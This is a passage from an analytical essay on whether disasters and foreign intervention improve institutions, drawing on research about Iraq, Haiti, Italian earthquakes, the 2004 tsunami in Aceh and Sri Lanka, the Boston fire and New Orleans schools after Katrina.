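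Iraq's courts show that the occupiers had an alternative to dismissing people by rank. Bremer set up a panel of foreign and Iraqi lawyers who individually reviewed the files of about 850 judges and cleared around 600. By April 2004 Iraqi judges were deciding more than 3,000 cases a month, a national record. ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), a study of the purge by a group that advises countries on dealing with past abuses, recommends individual vetting over dismissal by rank. Such vetting is slower, and someone must keep order in the meantime.

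Iraqis gained political rights. In 2002 Saddam's government announced that he had won 100% of the vote in a referendum. Since 2005 Iraqis have chosen between real rivals. But state capacity collapsed, and politicians used the purge of Baath Party members to apply the law in ways that suited them. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence before American troops left in 2011. When the jihadist group Islamic State took Mosul in 2014, several of its senior commanders were former officers of Saddam's army.

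### Regime change imposed from abroad

Judging whether Iraq was unlucky requires comparing it with other countries. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power overthrew a government. Earlier studies had often included military interventions that left the government in place, and had focused more on what the interveners did than on the country itself.

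Those studies had also not accounted for which countries get invaded. Suppose democracies mostly invade countries with a one in ten chance of becoming democratic anyway, and leave alone countries with a four in ten chance. Invaded countries will then become democratic less often even if the invasions have no effect. Monten and Downes tried to allow for this, and asked which features of a country made democracy more likely afterwards.

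"Forced to Be Free?", a 2013 study of foreign-imposed regime change by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce democracy. Interveners had little success unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous, and experienced in representative government. West Germany and Japan met all three conditions. Iraq had deep ethnic and sectarian divisions, an economy ruined by sanctions, and no experience of competitive elections since the monarchy fell in 1958. Iraq and Afghanistan are outside the study's sample, so they provide a modest test of its result. Neither contradicts it, and in Afghanistan the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

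With only seventy cases, and favourable conditions that tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which conditions matter. But the overall pattern counts against the claim that catastrophes produce better institutions. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, extends the data to two centuries and finds that imposed regime change raises the risk of civil war. He gives two reasons, according to the Cato Institute's notice for a talk on the book. First, the old army disintegrates, leaving armed men under no one's command. Second, the new government has to satisfy both a foreign patron and its own people, and pleasing one may alienate the other. The first reason fits Iraq closely, and it would apply even if Bremer had never signed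 his second order.

### Haiti's earthquake

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck about 25 kilometres west of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital. The government first put the death toll at more than 220,000, then raised it to 316,000 on the first anniversary without explaining how it had counted. A household survey led by Athena Kolbe produced an estimate of about 159,000. A draft report for the US aid agency, USAID, which leaked in 2011, estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, and a state that could not count its dead more accurately was probably already weak before the earthquake.

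Haiti's earthquake struck just before five on a Tuesday afternoon, when many officials were still at work. It wrecked the presidential palace, the parliament, the main courthouse, the tax authority's headquarters and, by the usual count, 28 of 29 ministry buildings. Estimates of the share of civil servants it killed range from about a sixth to a third. Many files were also lost, including land records in a country where people already fought over who owned land.

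A comparison with Chile gives some idea of how much Haiti's earlier weakness mattered. Six weeks after Haiti's earthquake, Chile had one of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy and killed roughly 525 people. Haiti's was shallower and much closer to a big city, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of that weakness. But Chile enforced a building code, and Haiti in practice had none. Haiti had also abolished its army in 1995, after a series of coups, and had relied on UN troops to help keep order since 2004. Charities and other private organisations ran most of its clinics and schools.

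### Aid that bypassed the state

In March 2010, donors meeting in New York pledged Haiti about $5.3 billion over two years and nearly $10 billion in all. Their slogan was "build back better", which Bill Clinton, by then the UN's special envoy for Haiti, had used after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

According to Clinton's UN office, the Haitian government received 1% of about $2.4 billion in emergency relief. The donors' own agencies and armed forces received about a third, and most of the rest went to UN bodies, international charities and private contractors. By the end of 2012, donors had disbursed some $6.4 billion in relief and reconstruction aid, of which about 9%, or less than $600 million, went through the government.

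Each donor had sensible reasons for bypassing the state. The ministries had lost their offices and many of their staff, Haiti had a long record of corruption, and people needed water and tents at once. But because all the donors did the same, Haiti's finance ministry got little practice at running large contracts. Aid organisations paid far more than the state, so capable officials left to work for them. Ministers could not plan a budget around projects that they did not control and sometimes did not know about. A family whose clinic came from a foreign charity had less reason to pay taxes, or to blame the health minister when the clinic closed. This is another example of Arthur's increasing returns, because each year of bypassing the state made it more sensible to do so the next year.

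Bypassing the state did not guarantee results either. USAID planned to build 15,000 houses but cut the target to 2,649 as costs rose. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010, when sewage from their camp contaminated a river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people.

Giving aid money directly to Haiti's government would not necessarily have produced better institutions. Under a scheme called Petrocaribe, Venezuela sold Haiti oil on easy credit, which left the government with around $2 billion to spend on development, much of it after the earthquake. Haiti's politicians controlled that money and did not use it to build a better state. State auditors later found inflated contracts, missing records and unfinished projects on a huge scale, and anger over this brought large crowds onto the streets in 2018.

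The police were a more encouraging example for a while. Foreign governments and the UN trained and paid for a Haitian force under Haitian command, which grew from under 10,000 officers in 2010 to about 14,000 by 2017. This shows that it was possible to build capacity inside the state after the earthquake. But the gain did not last. A Haitian Times article from November 2026, reproduced in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026), puts the force at roughly 10,000.

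### Gangs and foreign forces

Haiti last elected a president in 2016. Parliament stopped functioning in January 2020 because most members' terms had run out and nobody had organised an election. Gunmen killed the president, Jovenel Moïse, in July 2021. In early 2024 rival gangs united, freed thousands of prisoners and forced the acting prime minister to resign.

By late 2026 the gangs still held large areas of Port-au-Prince. The UN counted 1,167 people killed in three months (cited in Mendoza, *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026*, 2026). An unelected prime minister runs the country. The electoral council postponed the general election planned for December 2026 because of the violence, and the two rounds should now take place in July and October 2027 (ABC News, *Haiti announces new election dates as 2,000 Salvadoran troops help fight gangs*, 2026).

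Those troops arrived in October, after four Salvadoran technicians disappeared in the capital. They outnumber the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force already there, and a researcher who follows Haiti's gangs told the Associated Press that their chain of command and objectives "remain opaque". The Haitian Times counts six forces fighting the gangs, including the police, a small revived army and a task force led by an American military contractor. Tubman (2026) reports in *UN puts new focus on containing Haiti's gang violence* that the United States is again heavily involved, with money, logistics and political support. Some of these forces may retake territory, but soldiers who answer to El Salvador or to a contractor will take their skills home with them, much as the aid organisations did.

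The earthquake's contribution to Haiti's institutional weakness is hard to isolate. Politicians and businessmen were arming gangs years before 2010, and gangs took over most of the capital more than a decade after the earthquake. Smuggled American guns, the theft of public money and the failure to hold elections are more direct causes. But the earthquake killed officials and destroyed records that a poor state could not quickly replace, and the aid that followed mostly built capacity outside the state. Without the earthquake, Haiti's institutions might well still have been weak, though perhaps less so.

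Olson's mechanism had little chance to operate in Haiti. The 2010 earthquake badly weakened the ministries, while the few families who dominated imports and the politicians who dealt with them kept most of their wealth and connections. Reformers then faced much the same opponents as before, with fewer officials to carry out the reforms.

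## Two Italian earthquakes and the 2004 tsunami

We can't observe how Haiti would have developed without its earthquake. The closest substitute is to compare two places that went through similar disasters but had different outcomes. Italy's earthquakes in Friuli in 1976 and Irpinia in 1980 provide one such pair, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 provides another. Stokke, Törnquist and Sindre note in *Conflict Resolution and Democratisation in the Aftermath of the 2004 Tsunami* that the two areas the tsunami damaged worst, Aceh in Indonesia and the north-east of Sri Lanka, both had long histories of separatist war.

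### Friuli and Irpinia

On 6 May 1976 an earthquake killed nearly a thousand people in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy. On 23 November 1980 a stronger one killed nearly three thousand in and around Irpinia, a poor hill district east of Naples. The Italian government spent heavily on rebuilding both areas.

Comparing each region before and after its earthquake would show little, since all of Italy was growing richer. *Natural disasters, growth and institutions* (Barone and Mocetti, 2014) therefore uses the synthetic control method, which compares the damaged region with a weighted mix of unaffected ones. Suppose that for twenty years before an earthquake, output per head in the damaged region closely tracked a mix of 60% region A and 40% region B. The same mix after the earthquake gives an estimate of how the damaged region would have done without it. If output per head then rises from 100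 to 150 in the mix and from 100 to 165 in the damaged region, the earthquake and the response to it raised output by an estimated 10%. Barone and Mocetti used only Italian regions, so differences in national law or currency can't explain any gap.

In the first years after each earthquake, output per head stayed close to that of the stand-in because financial aid offset the losses. When Barone and Mocetti simulated what would have happened without the aid, the short-run effect was negative in both regions.

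After two decades, Friuli's output per head was roughly 23% above that of its stand-in, while Irpinia's was roughly 12% below. If both estimates are right, the ratio of Friuli's output per head to Irpinia's was about 40% higher than it would have been without the earthquakes (1.23/0.88). Most of the divergence came from total factor productivity, so it reflected how well each region used its workers and capital more than how much it rebuilt.

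Barone and Mocetti suggest that an earthquake and the aid that follows can raise or lower productivity. Owners may replace old buildings and machines with better ones and work more efficiently afterwards, but the aid may encourage corruption, distort markets and weaken social capital, the trust and habits of cooperation people rely on when dealing with strangers.

The history of the two reconstructions fits this account. In Friuli, the national government left much of the work to the regional government and the mayors, who gave priority to factories, then houses, then churches. In Irpinia, municipalities on the official damage list received money, and the list grew to 687 municipalities, many with little damage. The Camorra, the organised-crime groups of the Naples area, won building contracts, and ten years after the earthquake a parliamentary commission was still trying to trace the money.

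Barone and Mocetti also found that the bad outcome was more likely where institutions had been poor before the earthquake. This fits poorly with the hopeful view, which implies that a shock should do most good where bad institutions have trapped people. In Italy, the area with worse institutions fell further behind. They conclude that such shocks tend to widen the gaps between regions.

Two earthquakes are not enough to establish this. Friuli was also richer than Irpinia, closer to German and Austrian customers, and part of one of the few Italian regions with special powers of self-government. The stand-in accounts for differences that already showed in growth before the earthquake, but not for later events, such as the boom among small manufacturers in north-eastern Italy, unless the regions combined to make it shared them.

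The small number of Italian regions also limits how certain the results can be. Researchers usually check a synthetic control by pretending that the disaster struck each unaffected region in turn and seeing how large a gap appears by chance. Italy has 20 regions, and the two earthquakes mainly hit three of them, which leaves at most 17 for comparison. Even if the damaged region shows the largest gap of the 18, this would happen by chance about one time in 18.

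### Later work on Italian earthquakes

The Irpinia earthquake struck the border between two regions, Campania and Basilicata, which Barone and Mocetti treated as a single area. Zampollo's doctoral thesis, *The Economic Geography of Institutional Quality* (2025), separates them. Basilicata's regional government performed much better than Campania's on an index that the political scientist Robert Putnam and his colleagues built for 1978 to 1985. After the earthquake, output per head and value added per worker rebounded more strongly in Basilicata than in Campania.

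Zampollo found no significant effect of institutional quality on the total number of people moving, but fewer existing residents moved away from the area with better regional government and denser civic networks. The worse-governed area drew more newcomers, apparently because of a surge in demand from rebuilding, but its economy did not benefit.

This is a closer match than Friuli and Irpinia, because both sides of the border were in the south and suffered the same earthquake. But it is still a comparison of only two regions, and Fiat opened a large car plant at Melfi, in Basilicata, in the early 1990s, which would have raised output there however well the region was governed.

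Another chapter of the thesis concerns the earthquakes that struck central Italy in 2016 and 2017. Municipalities with generally better-qualified staff lost as many jobs and firms as others, but those whose staff had skills specific to the task lost substantially fewer. If that holds elsewhere, the number of surviving civil servants is a poor predictor of how well a state will cope.

Aksoy, Chupilkin and colleagues (2024) review several other Italian studies in *Unearthing the Economic and Social Consequences of Earthquakes*. In one, there was a lasting rise in support for authoritarian ideas in the places worst hit by the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, but not after the 2012 Emilia earthquake. The researchers attribute the difference to how reconstruction went and how much people still trusted institutions. In another, more young men finished high school after an earthquake in southern Italy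 because the government had exempted them from military service, and more of the girls around them did too. The exemption was an emergency measure, but the government could have adopted it without an earthquake.

The same review describes a study of more than 13,000 municipal election cycles between 1993 and 2015, in which earthquakes significantly raised sitting mayors' chances of re-election. Mayors ran the recovery and appeared in the news more often. Voters may have been rewarding good work, so this is weak evidence of entrenchment. Medieval Italy provides better evidence, because rulers there seem to have gained even from earthquakes that did no damage.

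### Bishops and earthquakes

In the year 1000, bishops or secular lords ruled the cities of northern and central Italy. Over the next three centuries, many of these cities became communes, where a council of citizens and elected consuls governed under a written constitution. Citizens could appeal to courts against abuses by officials. Only adult men who owned a house had political rights, but accountability and the rule of law improved greatly.

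Belloc, Drago and Galbiati (2015), in *Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities*, followed 121 Italian cities from 1000 to 1300. In 70 of them the ruler was a bishop, who also headed the local church. In the other 51 a count or similar lord ruled, and parish priests and monks looked after religion. The researchers matched the year each city became a commune with a catalogue of 28 earthquakes. They filled gaps in the catalogue by assuming that an earthquake recorded in several cities had also reached the cities between them.

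In the five years after an earthquake, the yearly chance of becoming a commune fell by 0.85 percentage points in bishops' cities relative to other cities. Few cities changed regime in any given year, so this drop brought the chance in bishops' cities to about zero. Earthquakes made little difference in cities under secular lords. The delay in bishops' cities disappeared within ten years.

Belloc and colleagues explain the delay by religion. People in medieval Italy believed that God sent earthquakes to punish sin, and after a tremor they hurried to appease him with processions, fasts and gifts. The bishop led these ceremonies, a role that a count did not have. The day after a violent earthquake in Modena in 1222, for example, the city's bishop led the clergy and citizens in a procession to purify the city. Frightened people who turned to the bishop as a priest also became more willing to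 obey him as a ruler, so the merchants and lawyers who wanted a commune had to wait.

Tremors that people felt but that did no damage also delayed the formation of communes in bishops' cities, so deaths and poverty can't be the whole explanation. Earthquakes also led to more church building and decoration in bishops' cities than in others, as one would expect if the quakes made people more devout and bishops took advantage of it.

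The result depends heavily on the earthquake of January 1117, which by Belloc and colleagues' count reached 92 of the 121 cities. When they leave it out, the estimated effect shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.26, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They also reassigned the earthquakes to random years and cities 10,000 times, and only 1.23% of these trials produced an effect as large as their original estimate. But that test can't rule out some other cause that affected bishops' cities just after 1117. For instance, popes and emperors quarrelled until 1122 over who could appoint bishops, and the quarrel must have mattered most where bishops ruled.

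If the finding is right, an earthquake helped whichever ruler people looked to for an explanation of it. Earthquakes did not keep the bishops in power for long, because trade, written contracts and guilds kept making citizens better able to govern themselves.

### The tsunami in Aceh and Sri Lanka

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 left about 226,000 people dead or missing in 14 countries, according to South Asia Hand's *Making Peace When Disaster Strikes*. Estimates for Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, range from about 130,000 to 170,000 deaths. About 31,000 people died in Sri Lanka.

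The two wars looked alike in some ways. The Free Aceh Movement, known as GAM, had fought the Indonesian government since 1976, and up to 15,000 people had died. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had fought the Sri Lankan government for two decades, and more than 60,000 people had died. Both conflicts had a truce in 2002. Aceh's collapsed in 2003, and Indonesia then declared a state of emergency and closed the province to almost all outsiders. Sri Lanka's ceasefire was still formally in force, but talks had broken down.

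GAM declared a ceasefire in Aceh the day after the tsunami, but the Indonesian army kept fighting. In January the army said it had killed 208 rebels in about three weeks, compared with an earlier rate of about 115 a month. Formal talks opened in Helsinki in late January 2005. By the second round, in February, GAM had dropped its demand for independence and asked for "self-government". The two sides signed an agreement on 15 August.

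Under the agreement, GAM gave up 840 weapons and disbanded its forces. Indonesia promised to withdraw the troops and police it had sent to fight the rebels, to free GAM prisoners, to legalise local political parties, and to let Aceh keep 70% of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources. Monitors from the European Union and from ASEAN, the association of south-east Asian states, checked that both sides complied.

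In Sri Lanka the Tigers accused the government of keeping aid from Tamil areas. In June 2005 the two sides agreed to share control of about $3 billion in aid through committees of officials, rebels and Muslims. A Sinhalese nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest and challenged the deal in the Supreme Court, which issued an injunction against it in July. In August an assassin killed the foreign minister, a Tamil whom the Tigers' supporters called a traitor. Enia reports in *Peace in its Wake?* that ceasefire monitors counted 190 killings between February and October 2005, compared with 60 in all of 2004. Full-scale war returned in 2006. The army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, and a UN panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months.

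### Why only Aceh made peace

The simplest explanation is that Aceh was already on its way to a settlement. *Armed Separatism and the 2004 Tsunami in Aceh* (Waizenegger 2007), which draws on 61 interviews from 2006, describes secret talks that Indonesia's vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, had begun during 2004. Four days before the tsunami, Kalla and a Finnish businessman invited the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari to mediate. The terms also predated the tsunami. Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, had offered amnesty and special autonomy while campaigning in September 2004, and GAM had refused.

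GAM was also losing the war. It had lost up to a quarter of its fighters in the previous two years, and some of its commanders wanted a way out of the conflict. The tsunami left 2,698 members of the Indonesian security forces dead or missing, while GAM, whose men were mostly in the hills, reported losing 70 combatants and about 100 members in flooded prisons. But Indonesia could bring in troops and ships from the rest of the country, and sent more than 6,000 reinforcements, while GAM's supply lines ran through the ruined coastal towns. The Tigers were far stronger than GAM. They held territory in the north-east of Sri Lanka, where they collected taxes and ran police and courts.

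Enia thinks that control of aid decided the outcome. A rebel group that feeds and houses people after a disaster shows that it can govern, and can then ask for more in negotiations. GAM tried to do this, but the Indonesian army blocked it, so GAM settled for less than independence. The Tigers ran relief in their own area fairly well, and the government's willingness to share aid gave them reason to think that pressing harder would get them more. When the aid-sharing deal fell through, they issued an ultimatum.

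Waizenegger's figures fit this argument badly. In the first 48 hours, 86% of the help that survivors in Aceh described came from private individuals and only 5% from the government. Survivors there rated relief at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 in Sri Lanka. Indonesia may still have won by preventing GAM from looking after people, but it did not win by showing that it could do so itself. Enia accepts that two cases can't test the theory.

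Beardsley and McQuinn (2009), in *Rebel groups as predatory organizations*, look at where the rebels got their money. The Tigers had lucrative sources of funds abroad, so they depended less on the people they ruled, and relief aid threatened their position. GAM had no such income and relied more on local people. When those people needed houses and boats, GAM had good reason to want foreign aid and a settlement that would let the aid in. This explains what Enia's theory does not, why the Tigers could go back to war among a population that had just lost so much.

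Geography may also have mattered. Le Billon and Waizenegger (2007), in *Peace in the wake of disaster?*, argue that the tsunami changed "governable spaces", roughly meaning who could control which areas and by what means. Before the tsunami, the army operated in Aceh with few outsiders present. During 2005, the province had 124 international and 430 Indonesian non-governmental organisations working in it, and it became harder for either side to fight or abuse civilians unseen. In Sri Lanka, aid had to cross a line between two rival administrations, so every delivery raised the question of who ruled. Governments also banned rebuilding in coastal buffer zones, citing safety. *Siting Conflict and Peace in Post-Tsunami Sri Lanka and Aceh, Indonesia* identifies these bans as a source of tension in both places.

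These explanations are compatible, and two wars are too few to separate their effects. But most rest on conditions that existed before the tsunami, such as GAM's losses, Kalla's talks and the Tigers' foreign income. The tsunami probably mattered most because it changed what Indonesians would accept. A year earlier, half of them had supported some form of military intervention in Aceh. After weeks of television coverage of the dead, most opposed a military solution. Many people in Aceh saw the tsunami as a message from God, as medieval Italians had seen their earthquakes, but in Aceh the belief added to the pressure for peace. Yudhoyono later said he had feared missing a "rare window of opportunity".

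Aceh's case is close to Kingdon's policy window, because a mediator and a proposal were ready when public feeling shifted. Sri Lanka's politicians had to draft an aid-sharing scheme during the crisis and did not agree on one for six months, by which time its opponents had organised. Both earlier truces in Aceh had failed, so the 2005 talks might well have failed too without the tsunami. The disaster seems more likely to have rescued or hastened a settlement than to have created one.

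### Aceh since the agreement

The peace in Aceh has lasted, and its political institutions changed quickly. In December 2006 voters elected Irwandi Yusuf, GAM's spokesman, as governor. Two years earlier he had escaped from jail in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, when the tsunami wrecked the building. The former rebels' party won the largest share of seats in the provincial parliament in 2009, and former GAM leaders have governed the province for most of the time since the war. Muzakir Manaf, who once commanded GAM's fighters, became governor in 2025. This is a large gain in political rights and accountability for a province that had been under a state of emergency.

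The rule of law has improved less. In 2006 Indonesia's parliament passed a law to carry out the agreement. According to Waizenegger, GAM and its allies objected that the law cut Aceh's share of resource revenue from 70% to between 15% and 55%, and that it dropped the promise to try soldiers in civilian courts for abuses against the Acehnese. A truth commission began work only in 2016. In 2019 a court in Jakarta sentenced Irwandi, by then in his second term, to seven years in prison for taking bribes connected with the special funds Aceh receives as an autonomous province.

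Aceh's politicians have also used their autonomy to restrict personal freedom. Before the tsunami, the province had already gained the power to apply Islamic law, but a much broader criminal code came into force in 2015. It punishes gambling, drinking alcohol, sex outside marriage and gay sex with public caning.

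## Boston after the 1872 fire and New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Boston provides the clearest evidence that destruction can free people from an arrangement they are stuck in. On 9 November 1872 a fire broke out in a warehouse basement, and by the next morning it had destroyed 776 buildings in the commercial centre. Within months, people in the city were saying the fire might have done Boston good. New Orleans offers a more direct test of whether catastrophes improve institutions, because Louisiana replaced almost all of the city's school system after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

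### The Boston fire

Boston in 1872 was growing fast and had almost no rules about what people could build, yet its centre was full of run-down buildings from when the city was smaller and poorer. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, attribute this to a spillover between neighbours. An owner who puts up a better building pays the whole cost, but nearby owners get part of the benefit because their plots are now on a more attractive street.

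Suppose that replacing an old warehouse with a grand one costs $10,000, including the rent the old one would still have earned. The new building is worth $8,000 to its owner if the neighbouring buildings are shabby and $14,000 if they are grand. Nobody rebuilds alone, because that would lose $2,000, though each owner would gain $4,000 if everyone rebuilt. After a large fire, they all have to rebuild.

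Boston's tax assessors valued land and buildings separately, so Hornbeck and Keniston could track both for each plot from 1867 to 1894. Between the assessment before the fire and the one after it, land values jumped on burned plots and on unburned plots up to five or six blocks away. The American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) puts the total gain at about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million value of the buildings that burned. By 1882, buildings in the affected area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire.

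Fires in single buildings are a good test of the explanation. If clearing away an old building were enough to raise the value of a plot, a small fire should do it as well as a large one. Hornbeck and Keniston studied such fires in the years before 1872 and found that land values typically did not rise. The owner presumably rebuilt, but the rest of the street stayed as it was.

This doesn't mean that Boston as a whole came out ahead. Chicago Booth's *What can natural disasters teach us about economic development* puts the damage at $75 million. Most of that was goods inside the buildings, which the comparison of $13 million with $12 million leaves out. The fire also killed between 13 and 20 people, depending on the count.

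The fire broke a lock-in in land use, not in government. Bostonians rebuilt under the same property law and were no better at acting together than before. An attempt to gather the bootmakers in one street mostly failed, and landowners mostly refused when the city wanted land for wider streets. The fire solved the problem once but left its cause in place, so as the new buildings aged, their owners would again have had reason to wait for one another to rebuild. A zoning rule or a redevelopment agency might have done more, without the destruction.

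### San Francisco and the Mississippi delta

The fire that followed San Francisco's 1906 earthquake destroyed more than 28,000 buildings. Siodla (2015) found in *Razing San Francisco* that by 1914, housing density in prominent residential neighbourhoods had risen at least 60% in burned areas relative to unburned ones, and a large gap remained in 2011. His *Clean slate* (2017) adds that developers converted burned land from housing to business use, partly by building far fewer single-family houses. New business districts appeared in areas that had shown little sign of becoming commercial.

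This change lasted longer than the effect of bombing on the relative sizes of Japanese cities, probably because a building fixes the use of its plot for decades. But people can bring about the same change deliberately. Siodla's summary of the research, *Differences in housing density* (2015), mentions the Mission Bay project, which the city's mayor began in 1998 on old industrial land that the fire had missed. The project has since narrowed the gap. Siodla also warns that he has not counted the harm the disaster did. People who lost their homes in 1906 moved into lower-paid work, and their children missed school.

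The 1927 flood on the lower Mississippi is closer to a test of whether a catastrophe changes institutions. White planters in the delta relied on black workers, whose wages they kept low by denying them schooling and civil rights. When the levees broke, planters had armed troops round up black workers and hold them in camps to stop them from leaving, but many left anyway. According to Chicago Booth, research by Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu shows that the black population of flooded counties fell by 14% between 1920 and 1930, and that planters there then bought more machinery than planters elsewhere. The flood changed farming in the delta, but few black people in Mississippi could vote until the 1960s.

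### The takeover of the New Orleans schools

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, killing more than a thousand people, flooding most of New Orleans and emptying the city for months. The city's public schools had ranked at or near the bottom in Louisiana, whose schools ranked near the bottom nationally, and the school district had a long record of corruption and mismanagement.

In November 2005 the Louisiana legislature passed Act 35, which let the state take over any New Orleans school that scored below the state average. Before that, it could do so only after a school had failed to meet state standards for four years. The state-run Recovery School District took over more than 100 schools, and the elected local board kept 13 of the better ones.

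The local board also dismissed its staff, most of them black, without assessing them individually. The Network for Public Education's *The Stories Behind the Statistics* (2025) puts the number dismissed at about 7,500. The board let the teachers' union contract expire in 2006. Lower courts later ruled that the board had violated the dismissed employees' rights, but Louisiana's supreme court overturned the ruling in 2014.

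Over the next nine years the state turned its schools into charter schools, which are publicly funded but run by private organisations under contract. These organisations could hire, pay and dismiss teachers as they saw fit. Families could apply to any school in the city. If a school missed the targets in its contract, the state closed it or gave it to another operator. The state eventually replaced more than 40 of the schools it had opened, in a city that had about 80 schools in a typical year.

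### What happened to the pupils

In *Taken by Storm*, Harris and Larsen (2018) estimated the effects by measuring how much results changed in New Orleans and subtracting the change in similar Louisiana schools that had no such reform, a method called difference-in-differences. The high school graduation rate in New Orleans rose by 17 to 20 percentage points, but rates were rising across the state, so Harris and Larsen attribute only 9 to 13 points to Katrina and what followed it.

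Researchers found that test scores in New Orleans rose by 0.40 to 0.47 standard deviations by 2014. That would move a pupil from the middle of the state's distribution to about the 66th or 68th percentile, a very large gain for a school reform. College entry rose by 7 to 11 percentage points, and college graduation by 2 to 3 points from a base of 10%.

In *The New Orleans Post-Katrina School Reforms*, a review of twenty years of research, Harris and Carroll (2025) estimate that the reforms raised high school graduation rates by 3 to 9 percentage points and college entry rates by 8 to 15. They report that most results peaked around 2015 and have been roughly flat since, apart from a fall and recovery around the pandemic. They attribute essentially all of the improvement to replacing the worst schools. If they are right, the gains came from a decade of school closures rather than from starting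 over in 2005.

Because New Orleans is a single district, the estimates are less certain than the number of pupils suggests. When Harris and Larsen used a method designed for this situation, most of their estimates remained statistically significant at the usual threshold, but some did not.

### Other explanations for the gains

Harris and Larsen make what seems a convincing case that the rise in test scores was not mainly due to poorer families staying away. About 80% of the pupils in grades 2 to 8 in 2007 had been in the city's public schools before the storm, and the results barely change when the analysis covers only returning pupils. Before Katrina, the returning pupils had scored slightly lower than the full group. Median income among public-school families fell by $736 in New Orleans and rose by $1,750 in the comparison districts. Harris and Larsen predict that changes of this kind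 would raise test scores by about 0.01 standard deviations, a tiny part of the total gain. The gains also built up year by year, whereas a richer intake would have raised scores at once.

Higher spending is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains. By 2014 New Orleans was spending $1,358 more per pupil than comparable districts, an increase of 13%. Harris and Larsen cite research on other places in which an extra $1,000 per pupil raised graduation rates by roughly ten points. At that rate, the extra money alone would have raised graduation rates by nearly 14 points, more than the whole effect they found. They reply that the old district had spent close to the state average and got poor results, so it would probably have wasted much of any increase. Spending on instruction fell by 10%, while spending on administration rose by 66%. The reforms plausibly made the extra money more effective,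 but nobody can separate the two effects, because New Orleans got the money and the reforms together.

Kristen Buras, who wrote the Network for Public Education critique, doubts the numbers because the state changed how it grades schools and charter schools allegedly altered pupils' marks. The grading changes matter less than she suggests, because Harris and Larsen compared pupils across Louisiana who sat the same tests. Altering marks could have inflated graduation rates, but it could not easily have inflated college entry, since those records come from outside the schools.

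Buras's point about how far the city had to go is better supported. On the share of pupils reaching the state's "basic" level, New Orleans ranked 67th of 68 districts in 2005 and has ranked between 40th and 57th since. On high school graduation, it rose from 63rd to 56th in 2015, then fell to 60th in 2021. Harris and Carroll's statement that the district has reached the middle of the state on most outcomes seems generous for graduation. FutureEd's *Education lessons from New Orleans*, another anniversary assessment, concludes that "the reforms worked". That is fair for the first decade's average results, but it leaves out who was harmed by the reforms.

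### Teachers and local control

Much of the harm fell on Black teachers. Their share of the city's teachers fell from 71% in 2005 to 49% in 2014, and has since recovered to at least 56%. The new teachers had less experience and left sooner. In a 2018–19 survey, 50% of New Orleans pupils said their teachers cared about them, compared with 63% in similar schools nationally. There is no such survey from before the storm, so the reform may not be the cause. Expulsions more than doubled in the early years, then fell to near their old level after the city set up a common system for deciding them.

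Voters also lost power, because for 13 years the school board they elected oversaw only a minority of their schools. The legislature voted in 2016 to end state control, and by July 2018 every school was back under the local board. But the charter operators kept the board's old powers over staffing, curriculum and teaching. In 2022 the legislature rejected a bill that would have let the board decide how much autonomy those operators have. The state gave up its emergency role on a fixed date, which is better than the ratchet effect would predict, but by then the system it had built had become the normal one.

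The school system that emerged in New Orleans is a mixed success as an institution. Officials hold schools to account for their results far more strictly than before, and the district teaches children better. But the elected board can often do little about parents' complaints, and many residents still resent that outsiders decided on the changes while residents were in shelters in other states.

The elected board has used its powers more actively in the past two years. In 2024 it opened a school that it runs directly. In 2025 the state raised the district's grade from C to B, mainly because of a jump in the number of A-rated schools, according to Jewson (2025) in *Compare 2025 school performance scores for New Orleans charters*. A newer policy allows the district to step in before a charter's contract runs out (Burgess 2026, *Lower 9th Ward’s only public school at risk*). The Lower 9th Ward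 school is one of four the district was considering closing in November 2026, according to Juhasz (2026) in *Low scores, high stakes*. Local control has evidently not ended the closing of weak schools.

### Whether the reform needed the storm

Most of the plan existed before Katrina. Louisiana had built a test-based rating system in the 1990s, passed a charter school law in 1995, and created the Recovery School District in 2003. By the time of the storm, the district had taken over five New Orleans schools and made them charters. The people behind these policies knew one another and knew what they wanted, so after the storm they needed only about ten weeks to get Act 35 through the legislature.

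The people behind the Recovery School District were poorly prepared to run a school system. Leslie Jacobs, who had done more than anyone to create the district, said that "we became the dog that caught the bus", in an interview quoted in *10 years after Katrina* (2015). When Katrina struck, the district had a handful of staff and ran no schools itself. It took until 2014 to hand the last of its schools to charter operators.

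Without Katrina, the state would probably have kept taking over failing schools a few at a time. The storm removed the obstacles to doing it all at once. Teachers and parents who might have fought the takeover were scattered across the country, and the old district had no pupils and no income. The storm also brought in foundation money and young teachers who wanted to help rebuild the city, neither of which reformers elsewhere could count on. Brookings' *Creating and sustaining a new kind of education system* notes that no other American city has gone as far.

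In 2010 Tennessee set up a school takeover body modelled on Louisiana's, without a disaster to prompt it, and used it mainly in Memphis. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found little or no effect on test scores there. Some Memphis schools that stayed under the local district and received extra money and new staff did better. This suggests that the New Orleans model was hard to reproduce and that schools could improve without it.

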